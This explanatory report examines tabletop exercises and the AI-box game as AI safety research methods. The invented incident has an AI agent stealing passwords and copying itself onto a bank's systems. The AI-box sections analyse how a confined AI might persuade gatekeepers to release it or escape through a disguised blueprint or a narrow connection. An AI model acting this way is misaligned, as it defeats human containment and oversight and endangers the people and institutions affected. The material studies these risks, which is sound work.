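# Role-play and tabletop exercises as a research method for AI safety: what they can test and how to read their results

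## What these exercises are and what they are used to find out

In a role-play or tabletop exercise, people take assigned roles, hear a situation described and decide what to do. One may play a head of government, another a company's chief executive, another a hostile power. Armies have trained officers this way for more than two centuries, and businesses, medical schools and political scientists have borrowed the method. Since 2017, researchers concerned with AI risks have used it to study how people and institutions might respond to AI systems that nobody has built yet or could safely test. The results are hard to interpret because the players are responding to an imaginary event. How much their decisions show about a real one depends on the rules, the players and the exact claim at issue.

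Authors use these terms loosely, so this report uses them as follows. An *exercise* is any structured role-play, tabletop or wargame used to study decisions. In a *tabletop exercise*, players respond in role to a developing scenario, usually in a discussion of a few hours. In a *wargame*, the players' decisions change what happens next and opposing sides may compete; the subject need not be war. A *red team* is a group of players who act as the adversary or look for ways a plan fails. A *run* is one playing of an exercise, and the same design may have one run or several hundred.

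### A two-turn example

The following exercise is invented, but its parts are standard. It has five players, a note-taker, and a facilitator who presents the scenario and guides the play. Two players act as the chief executive and the head of security of an AI company, a third as the duty officer of a national cybersecurity agency, and a fourth as the operations director of a bank. The fifth is the red team and plays the AI system from a separate table.

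The facilitator reads out the scenario. At seven on a Monday morning, the company's monitoring software flags one of its AI agents, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. 400 customers use the agent to maintain their computers. It has copied passwords from two of them, one of which is the bank, to an outside server, and nobody knows why.

The players have twenty minutes for the first turn. The company can restrict the agent at the two affected sites and investigate, or switch it off everywhere, which would leave some customers unable to run their payroll. The head of security wants to call the agency, but the chief executive would rather wait until they know more. They decide to restrict the agent without telling the agency. Meanwhile, the red-team player has written in a note to the facilitator that the agent will use the stolen passwords to install a copy of itself on the bank's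 machines. The facilitator puts the chance that the restriction stops this at one in three, rolls a die, and announces that it does not.

The second turn opens six hours later. Transfers at the bank are failing, and the government learns of the incident when the bank's director calls the agency. The duty officer demands a full shutdown, and the chief executive agrees. The facilitator rules that the shutdown works and that 90,000 people get their wages late.

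Then play stops and the debrief begins. The facilitator reveals the red team's note. The chief executive says she would have called the agency at once if she had known whom to ask for. The duty officer says he first wanted a list of the affected customers. The note-taker writes both remarks down.

Deciding what follows from the players' actions is called *adjudication*. In this exercise, the facilitator used both judgement and a die. Other designs use fixed rules or a separate group of adjudicators called a white cell. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) recommends a white cell where players might otherwise doubt the facilitator's objectivity. Adjudication affects what an observer may conclude, since the six hours of silence came from the people playing the company, while the agent's spread to the bank's machines came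 from one player's imagination, the facilitator's estimate and a die.

Real exercises vary in scale. The simplest format that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe is the decision game, which lasts an hour or two. Players read a prompt, answer questions about it and explain their reasoning, but their decisions usually don't change the story. The invented exercise would have been a decision game if it had ended after the first turn. At the other extreme, a full-scale wargame can run for more than a week and take a year to plan. Turns can also represent much more than six hours. In the early AI strategy games that Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, each turn covered one or two years, and a game had four to eight turns. In the debriefs, players also recorded any disagreement with the facilitator's rulings, as a check on the facilitator's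 biases.

Specialists disagree about which of these exercises count as wargames. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, helped write an academic definition that requires human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. When she began collecting historical games for an archive, she found that many did not fit the definition. She also found that records had become less detailed. In the 1960s stenographers took down what players said word for word, but modern sponsors mostly get a polished summary, from which readers cannot reconstruct the reasoning or spot flaws in the data.

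### Why AI safety researchers use them

Much of what AI safety researchers want to know concerns systems that do not exist and so cannot be observed. Crises of the relevant size are rare, and each happens only once, under one set of conditions. Some decisions also cannot be tried for real. For example, no government will release an AI system into its banks to test how quickly the responsible agency finds out. Political scientists face the same obstacles with nuclear war, which is why *Wargaming for International Relations Research (2021)* recommends games to them for studying rare events and matters where evidence is hard to observe.

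The obvious alternative to an exercise is a computer simulation, in which the modeller has to assume how people behave. Andrew Reddie, who founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, explains in a podcast (McBrien, Reddie and Patja, 2024, *Wargaming's Past, Present, and Future with Andrew Reddie*) that this is a weakness because how people behave under pressure is often what researchers want to find out. An exercise uses real people instead, but someone still has to make up how the future AI system behaves.

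Avin and colleagues draw on earlier writers on games and forecasting to list five conditions that make a question suitable for the method. The outcome should depend on several parties whose decisions interact, their options should be unclear, and large organisations may have to work together. The parties should also be in conflict, and the expected changes should be large, since a forecaster can simply extrapolate small ones. International competition over advanced AI meets all five conditions. The question of whether a particular monitoring tool catches password theft meets hardly any of them, and an engineer would do better to test the tool.

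### From political gaming to AI strategy

Prussian officers developed the modern wargame to teach strategy, and the US Naval War College later used it to prepare for a war in the Pacific. Games about diplomacy and political crisis came much later. In 1959 Bloomfield wrote in *Political Gaming*, a paper for the US Army War College, that the political exercise was so new that people still found it odd for grown men to play it, though it was already attracting serious interest. During the Cold War, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and the economist Thomas Schelling used games to study large strategic questions about the contest with the Soviet Union.

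Senior US officials took part in the Sigma games, which the government ran from 1962 to 1967. In her Hoover Institution interview, Schneider says that in the two games of 1964, colonels, generals and senior civilians met every day for two weeks to recommend policy on Vietnam. They reported to a group of principals that included the director of the CIA and the Air Force chief of staff. A control group of regional and military experts decided how well the bombing worked, how public opinion moved and how North Vietnam responded. The American side escalated step by step and failed in the game, but the officials who had played went on to advocate the same policy in the real war.

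Schneider concludes that the games foretold what happened, and they did, but much of the foresight came from the control group, whose members decided what the bombing achieved. The players contributed the gradual escalation. If the control group had been more optimistic about air power, the same players making the same moves might have won.

The first AI strategy role-play took place in July 2017. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, devised it with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. For the first two years, players picked their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided the results based on their own view of the world. By early 2020, Avin and colleagues had held more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. Players enjoyed the games, but their freedom made it hard to find patterns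 across games, which is one reason the group moved in 2019 to a more structured design, Intelligence Rising.

### Four research purposes, and training

Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, sorts policy games into four types by what their designers want to learn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise these types, and designers could adapt the invented incident to any of them.

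| Purpose | What the designers are after | The password incident, redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a system | Experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop | Bank, agency and company staff play it through and map who depends on whom |
| Comparing conditions | How decisions differ when circumstances differ | Some groups play under a legal duty to report within an hour, others without one |
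| Finding new options | Courses of action outside current practice | The rules forbid both shutdown and restriction, and players must devise something else |
| Evaluating performance | How players' actions measure up to a standard | An assessor checks each step against the company's written incident plan |

A single session rarely serves all four purposes. According to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, broad questions tend to produce a list of topics for further analysis, while focused questions tend to produce a specific hypothesis. The search for new options is especially slow. Bartels points out that the usual example, the tactics developed at the Naval War College between the world wars, came from decades of varied games, with staff analysing each round before they designed the next.

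All four purposes involve collecting data. Training is meant to prepare players and collects data only incidentally, if at all. Many exercises aim at both research and training, as Avin and colleagues' game did from the start, and this causes trouble when a sponsor mistakes the experience of playing for a finding. Reddie gives the example of a game that prepares an incoming secretary of state for a crisis. The game succeeds if the secretary learns whom to call and where to go. He says people often make the mistake of later citing an interesting turn in such a game as evidence of how a conflict with China would go. Bartels also warns that players can learn something false from a vivid role-play, and that the experience will fix it firmly in their minds.

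The AI companies' own contingency exercises are a form of training. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, Axios, 9 October 2026) reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms were privately working through scenarios for the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and said that it does not treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning includes red-teaming worst cases, but its main aim, according to Curi, is to educate members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that would follow a disaster.

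Such sessions may well prepare the people who take part, but they offer an outsider very little evidence about how Congress or the public would behave. Curi reports that the planners assume Democrats will move fast to shut AI down, and an exercise that starts from that assumption cannot be evidence for it. The report's most striking claim, that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months, comes from what insiders told a journalist rather than from any exercise.

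### Five kinds of claim

Somebody who watched the password exercise might leave with any of five claims, and each needs different support.

The most modest claim is that a company can leave the government uninformed for six hours without anyone at the table intending to deceive it. This is a *possibility claim*, and one sound case is enough to establish it. A case is sound if the players produced the result within reasonable rules and the facilitator did not write it in. The company's silence meets this test, but the agent's spread through the bank does not. The AI-box game, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another person into releasing it, is meant to establish a claim of this kind.

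A claim about frequency, such as that companies usually delay, requires many independent runs with players who resemble the real decision-makers. Reddie mentions think-tank games whose casualty figures made the news after a single run. Nobody could tell whether the figure was an upper bound, a lower bound or an average. Schneider's International Crisis Wargame Series, on cyber vulnerabilities and nuclear command, had 580 players over three years. They played in about 115 teams, and because teammates decide together, the number of independent cases is closer to 115 than to 580.

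Testing whether a legal duty to report makes companies call sooner requires two versions of the exercise that differ only in that duty, with players randomly assigned to versions and enough runs of each to distinguish an effect from chance. Schneider ran the same nuclear game with NATO players and in South America, where military officers were more willing to strike early at the other side's nuclear forces. She suggests this is because NATO officers have heard fifty years of talk about nuclear stability. She may be right, but the groups were not randomly assigned and differ in many other ways. Reddie adds that dice also make comparisons harder, because the record reflects the roll as well as what players wanted to do.

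The duty officer's wish for a customer list supports a claim about what players *say they would need*. The evidence for that claim is an accurate record of requests from people who know the job. This record doesn't show whether the list would have helped, and a player who has never worked a night shift at such an agency may confidently ask for the wrong thing.

The last is a prediction that the company *will* delay when such an incident happens. Supporting it requires a track record of forecasts written down beforehand and checked against events, counting misses as well as hits. Specialists disagree about whether exercises can meet that standard. Teaching material from the Hoover Institution says that wargames do not predict what will happen in a conflict or crisis, and that their value lies in showing why and how an outcome came about. Avin and colleagues are more hopeful, and cite studies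 by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong. In those studies, people who only imagined themselves in the other party's position were bad at forecasting decisions in conflicts, even if they were experts, while groups who took the roles and interacted came much closer to the real parties' decisions.

That result is good evidence that role-play works better than unaided imagination for conflicts between people, in cases where the researchers could look up the outcome. Sigma is weaker evidence because it is a single success that historians picked out after they knew how the war had ended. An exercise about a future AI system can't yet be checked against a real outcome, and its players respond partly to a facilitator's guess at what the system would do.

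## How rules decide what is tested: the AI-box game

The AI-box game has two players, one decision and no facilitator, so it is easy to see how its rules affect what a result can mean. One player plays an AI confined to a computer, and the other plays the gatekeeper, the only one who can release it. They exchange typed messages for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out.

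### The dispute of 2002

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, devised the game because he kept having the same argument. Someone would propose building an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, and keeping it there until they were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky would object that a "transhuman" AI, one far more capable than any person, would talk the programmers into releasing it. The other person would reply that they couldn't imagine any words that would change their mind, because they could always say no.

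Yudkowsky played the game in March 2002 and again that July, then announced it to a mailing list in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002). When a list member asked what such a game would prove, Yudkowsky answered that people kept claiming not even a transhuman AI could persuade them against their will, and that the point was to show they were wrong.

If a person claims that nothing could persuade them, one conversation that does persuade them refutes the claim. Yudkowsky's own position was much stronger. He thought that a transhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text terminal, which no game between two humans can show directly.

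For the first two runs, the players agreed in advance only that the conversation would stay secret and last at least two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second run, based on his experience of both. He says he had followed the AI player's restrictions anyway, but the gatekeepers had no list of restrictions, and he wished he had thought to specify one. A designer who writes the rules after seeing the results may write rules that favour those results. That risk seems small here, since the gatekeeper's restrictions mostly help the AI player and Yudkowsky won both runs without them. But outsiders cannot know what the first two gatekeepers thought they were allowed to do.

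### What each rule does to the question

For the AI player to win under Yudkowsky's protocol, the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and by choice. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count, and neither does persuading them to accept a complex blueprint or grant a narrow internet connection that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The AI player also may not bribe or threaten the actual person playing the gatekeeper. These limits confine the test to persuasion. They also make a gatekeeper's victory weaker evidence that a real AI would have stayed contained, because a gatekeeper could accept the blueprint, refuse to release the AI and still win.

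Until the minimum time is up, the gatekeeper must keep talking, and may not turn away to listen to music or threaten to destroy the hardware if the AI argues for its freedom. But the gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. In most role-plays, a player might do something only because the role seems to call for it. A gatekeeper can always reply that this is just a game and the AI is staying in the box, so one who releases it has passed up an easy way to refuse. The duty to keep talking, however, makes it harder to hold out, since a real gatekeeper who felt their resolve weakening could leave the room.

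Tuxedage, an experienced player, thought these rules were still too generous to gatekeepers. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) complains that a gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse other websites during the game, and sets out new rules that ban both. The new rules make the game a better test of what happens to somebody who pays attention, but a worse test of the original claim that a person can always just say no, since typing "k" for two hours is a way of saying no.

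The AI player dictates the result of every test. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to have provided one, and both players must then treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper examines the AI's source code, the AI player decides what the examination finds, and can also decide how the AI was built. In most exercises, a facilitator would settle these matters instead. Yudkowsky justifies this rule by assuming an AI advanced enough to rewrite its own code and disguise its own thoughts. Because the rules are based on that assumption, no number of runs can show whether inspection would expose a dangerous AI.

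The gatekeeper has some protection against abuse of this power, because they can disregard the test results and have the final say in any disagreement about the protocol. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2002 that the AI player therefore cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting that consent would itself be informative.

A single gatekeeper has both the physical ability and the recognised right to release the AI. The gatekeeper can bring up advice from imaginary friends, which the AI player must then answer, but cannot talk to real friends or require the AI to face a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player immediately announces that a week has passed, so the character has had a week to reflect but the person playing the character has had no time. A reader of *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, a report by a losing AI player,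 said he would respond to a plausible argument from a real AI by thinking about it overnight and perhaps consulting some other clever people, neither of which the game allows.

Finally, the players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. Secrecy spares them embarrassment, because the AI player is free to lie and to ignore the ordinary ethics of persuasion, but it also limits what anyone else can learn from a run.

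Yudkowsky did not intend these rules to produce an even contest. When Anders Sandberg, another list member, suggested trying the idea with his gaming group, Yudkowsky asked him to label any result as role-play. He explained that a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance of winning, whereas finding that the AI player had no chance would have been a valid answer to his question. In other exercises too, a designer who adjusts the rules until both sides can win has partly decided in advance how often each side wins.

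### What happened when people played

Nathan Russell, the gatekeeper in March 2002, released the AI. So did David McFadzean in July, even though he knew that Russell had done so and had said that this proved nothing. When a list member marvelled that two hours of conversation could change a firm mind, Yudkowsky pointed out that the game with McFadzean had lasted about four hours, because the AI player can continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen.

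Yudkowsky later played three more games, which he described in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). These opponents offered him far more money than the first two games involved. He thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. He won the first of the three, lost the next two, and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

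His total is therefore three releases in five runs. He never added the later games to his original page, which still lists two runs and two releases. One reader of the 2008 post said they had known only about the successes. We also can't tell from the five runs why the results got worse. The later gatekeepers had more money at risk and less conviction, and Yudkowsky may simply have met people who were harder to persuade.

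Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, the largest series of games. According to LessWrong's reference page *AI Boxing*, he and Yudkowsky each persuaded the gatekeeper to release them in many of their games, but not all. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers came to him and had to listen for at least two hours, while Corwin approached his subjects himself and set no time limit.

Tuxedage played the AI and lost in January 2013. Later that year, Tuxedage won the two games mentioned in the title of Tuxedage's report, one as gatekeeper against a player called Fjoelsvider and one as the AI against a player called SoundLogic. Tuxedage lost two more games in September. Tuxedage at first believed that only Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had ever won as the AI, out of a great many games, and then added one other victory in an edit. That count seems to omit Corwin's series, so even a keen player did not have a complete record.

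Asked afterwards whether releasing the AI still seemed right, SoundLogic said after some thought that it did not, but that the decision had been more than a momentary lapse. The protocol requires the release to be voluntary but does not require the gatekeeper to keep believing it was right. That is reasonable, because an AI would need the gatekeeper's agreement only once.

Other AI players have reported losses. One lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. The report *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* (2022) describes another who prepared a new strategy but lost to a player called DaemonicSigil.

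The fullest account by a losing gatekeeper is *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, by a software engineer who writes as Datawitch. Datawitch thought it impossible to lose to anyone of roughly equal ability, and did little to prepare. The opponent was a housemate called Ra, and the two typed from separate rooms. After about four hours, Datawitch released the AI, exhausted and barely able to believe it. Contrary to the protocol, the players staked no money and did not announce the game publicly beforehand, though Datawitch had told a few friends about it and promised to write it up.

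Datawitch summarises the rules as giving the gatekeeper an automatic win after two full hours. By that summary, Datawitch had already won before releasing the AI. Under Yudkowsky's protocol, the game could continue for as long as the gatekeeper kept talking, so the release counted. McFadzean's game also ran for about four hours, and both gatekeepers would have kept the AI in if they had stopped at the first permitted moment. Two games are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the length of the conversation matters at least as much as the gatekeeper's initial resolve.

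### From a human persuader to a more capable AI

The argument from these games to advanced AI is that a human using only text has persuaded someone who was determined to refuse, so an AI better at persuasion than that human could do at least as well. A determined gatekeeper is therefore not enough to keep such an AI confined.

This works well against the boast that provoked the game. As Yudkowsky observes in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, people who cannot think of an argument that would convince them have shown only that they haven't found one yet. Datawitch could not imagine losing either. The humans who played the AI also had handicaps that a real AI might not have. They were no cleverer than their opponents, had only a few hours, and could not win by trickery.

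A box also has to hold every time, so the fact that gatekeepers usually win is little reason to think it is safe. If an AI had a 1% chance of persuading its gatekeeper on any given day, independent of other days, the chance of at least one release within 100 days would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The games cannot show whether 1% is close to the true figure.

The argument is weaker when it moves from the game to reality. One reader objected to Datawitch that if gatekeepers know releasing Ra will have no effect on the world, their choice shows little about what they would do if they believed otherwise. Hal Finney had a similar doubt in 2002, in the message that Yudkowsky answered about McFadzean's game. Finney wondered what consequences the gatekeepers had imagined and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box.

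Datawitch replies that the stakes are lower in the game but that resisting is also much easier, since a real gatekeeper might have to resist something far more intelligent as a full-time job. Datawitch concludes that the AI players' successes are at least weak evidence about superintelligence. That seems about right, but the two differences do not cancel out. An AI's greater ability supports this conclusion only if gatekeepers in the game give way for reasons that would also apply with a real AI. If a gatekeeper gave way because nothing was at stake, the result would not apply when the stakes are high, however capable the AI.

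Yudkowsky also chose his opponents for their confidence. His stated policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing as a safety strategy and said they could not imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them to let it out. He needed such opponents to refute that belief, but they are a poor sample of the people an AI company might put in charge of a dangerous system, because a sensible company would prefer guards who worried about being persuaded and had prepared for it. Corwin's subjects had not volunteered in this way, which makes his series a useful complement, but people whom one player happens to approach are not a representative sample either.

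Another of Datawitch's readers wrote that prisoners and prison officers play something like this game every day, and the prisoners almost always lose. A second reader replied with examples of real escapes, but those prisoners had got away from an escort or out of the building, and none of the cases involved persuading an officer. The comparison is imperfect because prisoners are not more intelligent than their guards, but it does draw attention to the safeguards around a prison officer. Officers have colleagues, supervisors and shifts that end, and they face punishment if they open the wrong door. Yudkowsky's rules remove nearly all of these safeguards, so the game cannot show that a box would fail if it had them.

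He would answer that he was testing a proposal people had really made, in which the programmers talk to the AI until it convinces them that it is safe. Companies have since moved away from that approach, and Datawitch points out that OpenAI and Google connected their AI systems to the internet within months of launching them. But one commenter on the same account argues that the question still matters, because part of the safety screening at AI companies involves a person reading a model's writing and deciding whether to approve the model for contact with the world. Employees who think nobody could talk them into the wrong decision may be as overconfident as the gatekeepers were. But an employee can take longer than two hours and ask a colleague.

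Published accounts may also overrepresent wins by the AI player, because a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to write about. One commenter on Datawitch's account, who had won "predictably" as gatekeeper, wondered how many similar results had gone unreported. Another mentioned winning easily against a friend in about 2015. Missing gatekeeper wins would make the AI player's success rate look too high, but they would not weaken the claim that an AI player can win, which needs only one sound success. Yudkowsky's protocol partly addresses the underreporting by saying that players should announce a game publicly before it starts. It also suggests that the loser report the result, so that nobody has to take the winner's word for it.

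### The secret conversations

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret because he did not want people to read a transcript and decide that it would not have convinced them. He gave this reason on 9 July 2002, when a list member asked to see the first two conversations. As long as people did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper, he reasoned, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it could not happen to them.

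He has a point, because an AI player adapts to one particular person. A reader who is unmoved by the transcript learns only that an approach meant for somebody else would have failed on them. But secrecy also protects a bad argument from criticism. If the gatekeeper gave way for a reason peculiar to the game, a transcript is the obvious place for readers to find that out.

*About the AI Box Experiment* (2011) points out that outsiders can observe only that Yudkowsky persuaded someone to post a message saying they had let him out. The message would look the same whether the gatekeeper was really persuaded to release a fictional AI, agreed to report a release because it would make people take AI risk more seriously, or accepted a real-world payment, which the rules forbid. A commenter on Datawitch's account raised the second possibility. Yudkowsky denies having bribed anyone or otherwise violated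 the spirit of the experiment, and nothing in the record contradicts him.

This matters more for the AI-box game than for most exercises, because its possibility claim may rest on a single run, and nobody can judge whether that run is sound without knowing how the players reached the result. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence. The early advance announcements and the gatekeepers' own reports make the evidence somewhat better than an ordinary anecdote, but they cannot rule out the critics' explanations.

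A second argument for secrecy is that publication might change the behaviour the game is supposed to reveal. Datawitch says that the conversation with Ra would have been different without an expectation of privacy. A commenter on the same account adds that a gatekeeper who knew the log would appear online would have a strong incentive never to give in, to avoid becoming known as the one who did.

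A trusted reader could solve much of this problem. One commenter on Datawitch's account proposed that the players show their log to a third party, who would publish only the answers to a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a real bribe and whether the gatekeeper had given in to spread the word about AI safety. Something similar happened in 2013, when a person who had read the log of Tuxedage's game against SoundLogic confirmed that the players had followed the rules. That makes it one of the better-supported releases on record. Readers also need to know why SoundLogic gave in and whether the reason depended on its being a game, which this check did not cover.

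Finney proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game, suggest reasons for keeping the AI in the box, and publish the exchange. Readers could then judge how firm the gatekeeper's commitment had been before it failed. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time. Public questioning would also have given gatekeepers a position to defend, which would make them harder to persuade and perhaps more like people with a real job to protect.

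### A committee in place of one gatekeeper

Yudkowsky listed several variants for others to try, most of which replace the single gatekeeper with a group. In the simplest, the AI player must convince all or a majority of a committee's members. He warned that these variants would take much more time, which he said he did not have.

Whether a committee is safer than a single gatekeeper depends on the voting rule and on how easy each member is to persuade. Suppose there are three gatekeepers, the AI player has the same chance *p* of persuading each one, and their decisions are independent. The values of *p* below are only for illustration.

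| What it takes to release the AI | Chance of release | If *p* = 30% | If *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single gatekeeper agrees | *p* | 30% | 60% |
| All three members agree | *p*³ | 3% | 22% |
| At least two of three agree | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 22% | 65% |
| Any one of three acts alone | 1 − (1 − *p*)³ | 66% | 94% |

Requiring a unanimous vote makes release much less likely, whether the gatekeepers are hard or easy to persuade. A majority rule helps when they are fairly hard to persuade, but once each is more likely than not to give way, it makes release more likely than with a single gatekeeper. The worst arrangement lets any member open the box alone. Yudkowsky proposed a game of this sort, in which each gatekeeper is able to free the AI alone but has the right to do so only when all of them act together.

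Real committee members would not decide independently, though, and the main reason to run the game would be to find out how they influence each other. A doubtful member might notice the flaw in an argument that had nearly persuaded a colleague. Or the first member to be convinced might convince the rest, because they trust that person more than the AI. Yudkowsky's version lets the AI talk secretly with any member, who may then describe the conversation to the others truthfully or falsely. Running this version would test whether members report what they have heard and whether the others believe them. These are questions about how organisations behave, so a gatekeeper's boast about their own willpower doesn't help answer them.

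Another suggestion was to have one gatekeeper play an entire committee. This would be much easier to arrange but would lose most of the benefit, because the person under pressure would have to invent the colleagues' objections. Someone who has run out of reasons to refuse is unlikely to think of a good one by switching characters.

Yudkowsky also suggested a version in which the gatekeeper can free the AI but isn't authorised to. The AI player would then have to persuade someone to break their organisation's rules, as a real AI might try to do with a night janitor who has a mobile phone. Employees would find breaking the rules harder to justify to themselves than making an official decision to release the AI, but a company may have hundreds of people with some form of access and only a few with the authority to decide.

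The last variant lets the AI win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a disguised means of escape, such as the blueprint that the original rules exclude. A third party would read the chat and decide whether this had happened. That would bring the game closer to a real security test, and at least one outsider would know what the players had said. But the result would depend partly on the judge, who would have to decide whether the machine in the blueprint could have let the AI out, even though neither exists.

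## What players stand to gain or lose

Most of Yudkowsky's variants change who has to agree before the AI goes free. But whether people agree also depends on what they stand to gain or lose by agreeing. An exercise can attach gains or losses to a decision in three ways. *Payments* are money, or anything else of value, that players take home or hand over. *Written goals* are the objectives players are given in the rules or the role description. *Social consequences* include embarrassment, a damaged reputation and having to justify a decision to someone whose opinion matters.

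In the invented password exercise, the player acting as chief executive could be paid $50 if her company avoids a lawsuit, be told on her role card that she wins by keeping her customers, or know that a former regulator will question her in the debrief. Any of these would make her think harder about calling the agency, as a real chief executive would. But for the $50, she may gamble with the company in ways a real chief executive never would. The role card tells her to put customers before the public, and if she expects the regulator's questions, she may call the agency mainly to please him.

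### Ten dollars to keep the AI in the box

In the AI-box game, the AI player pays the gatekeeper a sum agreed in advance if the AI stays in the box. Yudkowsky set the sum at $10 for his game with Russell and $20 for his game with McFadzean, and his protocol rules out any other material stake. Gatekeepers who released the AI therefore gave up only a small prize and lost nothing they already owned.

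A gatekeeper may value other things more than the $10 prize for refusing to release the AI, though some outsiders thought the prize should have been enough. One forum commenter quoted in *Shut up and do the impossible!* couldn't see why anyone would take the AI player seriously with $10 available. People often spend that much on an evening's entertainment, and a gatekeeper may be curious about what happens after a release, feel rude refusing for the twentieth time, or want a good story to tell. These motives would matter much less if a real and possibly dangerous AI were asking.

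Gatekeepers risked embarrassment as well as money. Players announce a game beforehand and report its result, so a gatekeeper who had insisted that nothing could persuade them, and then lost, had to admit publicly that they had been persuaded. That probably hurt more than losing $10.

Other arrangements would make release more expensive:

| Arrangement | Gatekeeper keeps the AI in | Gatekeeper releases it | Cost of releasing it |
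|---|---|---|---|
| Game with Russell | receives $10 | receives nothing | $10 |
| Game with McFadzean | receives $20 | receives nothing | $20 |
| Even bet of $20 | receives $20 | pays $20 | $40 |
| An offer made to Yudkowsky before his later games | pays nothing | pays $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Tuxedage's price for further games | pays $300 | pays $750 | $450 |

Yudkowsky suggests the even bet as a way to make the game harder for the AI player. It doubles the gatekeeper's cost of releasing the AI, and the gatekeeper now has to pay out of their own pocket. He later accepted offers of much larger stakes for three more games, after checking that his opponents could afford to lose the money.

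Small stakes make release too easy, because curiosity or politeness can decide the result. That is unlikely at $5,000, but a payment that large creates a different problem. Suppose the gatekeeper becomes convinced, within the story, that the AI is harmless and could cure cancer. Someone in that role ought to release it, but doing so would cost the player $5,000. If the player refuses, an observer can't tell whether the argument failed or the player wanted to keep the money. A real gatekeeper would have strong reasons on both sides, because releasing a dangerous AI could be a disaster and locking up a safe one would waste its benefits. The payment reproduces only the reasons to refuse, so it probably makes players too reluctant to release the AI.

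Yudkowsky won both games with small stakes but only one of the three with large stakes, which fits the idea that money matters. The gatekeeper who lost the large-stakes game later said he had meant to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky did it. Still, if three of the five gatekeepers were going to give way whatever the stakes, there would be a 30% chance that both small-stakes gatekeepers were among them.

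Whether players are paid or have to pay also affects who plays. After winning as the AI in 2013, Tuxedage asked future gatekeepers for $300 whatever the outcome and another $450 if the AI won. One reader of Tuxedage's report said that people who weren't curious were unlikely to play, let alone pay to. A fee like this attracts people who want to find out what could persuade them, whereas a company guarding a dangerous AI would want people who don't need to find out.

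### What real money changes

Economists usually pay experiment participants according to their decisions, while psychologists often rely on participants' willingness to try hard without such payment. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared no payment, low payment or high payment. They included studies they knew of and others they found by searching four leading economics journals, and they invite readers to treat the result as an informed essay. They most often found that payment did not change average performance.

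Payment helped most when extra effort could improve the result. In one study, participants tried to recall accountancy checks from a list they had seen earlier. Those paid for each correct answer recalled 12.0 checks on average, against 9.8 for those on a flat fee. The incentive made little difference when participants only had to recognise the checks on a new list. Payment can also make performance worse. In another study, participants predicted which students had won honours and were given a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned ten cents a prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63% right.

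Unlike these tasks, most decisions in an AI exercise have no correct answer. Camerer and Hogarth found that in such cases, people with nothing at stake tend to describe themselves as more generous and more willing to take risks than they are when money is involved. When researchers asked people whether they would buy a juicer, some chocolate or a calculator, 31% said yes, but only 9% bought when the offer was real. A player who promises to share a safety discovery with a rival company is also making a hypothetical choice, and might not share a real one.

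Unpaid players may also act out of boredom. In one type of experiment, participants repeatedly bet on which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on at random 60% of the time, someone who always bets on red will be right 60% of the time. Many people instead bet on red about 60% of the time, so they are right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). When correct bets pay more, they move towards always choosing red. One explanation is that they find the task dull and enjoy the variety. The same motive could lead a player to launch a cyberattack during a long crisis exercise, mainly because little has been happening.

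Even when payment doesn't change the average result, it often reduces the spread, probably by making careless players concentrate. In a study of five-person committees, each member earned more the closer the committee's choice came to the one they preferred. Raising the rate from a few cents to between one and three dollars per unit barely moved the average choice, but it made the committees' choices much less scattered. This matters for small exercises, where one player who isn't trying can lead the whole group to a strange result.

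Most of the effects in the review came from paying people something rather than nothing. Doubling the sum, or multiplying it by 20, usually added little, and Camerer and Hogarth saw little reason to expect much from very large payments. This gives some reason to doubt that the money explains Yudkowsky's later defeats. But $5,000 is 250 times the $20 that McFadzean gave up, a far larger increase than most of those the experiments tested.

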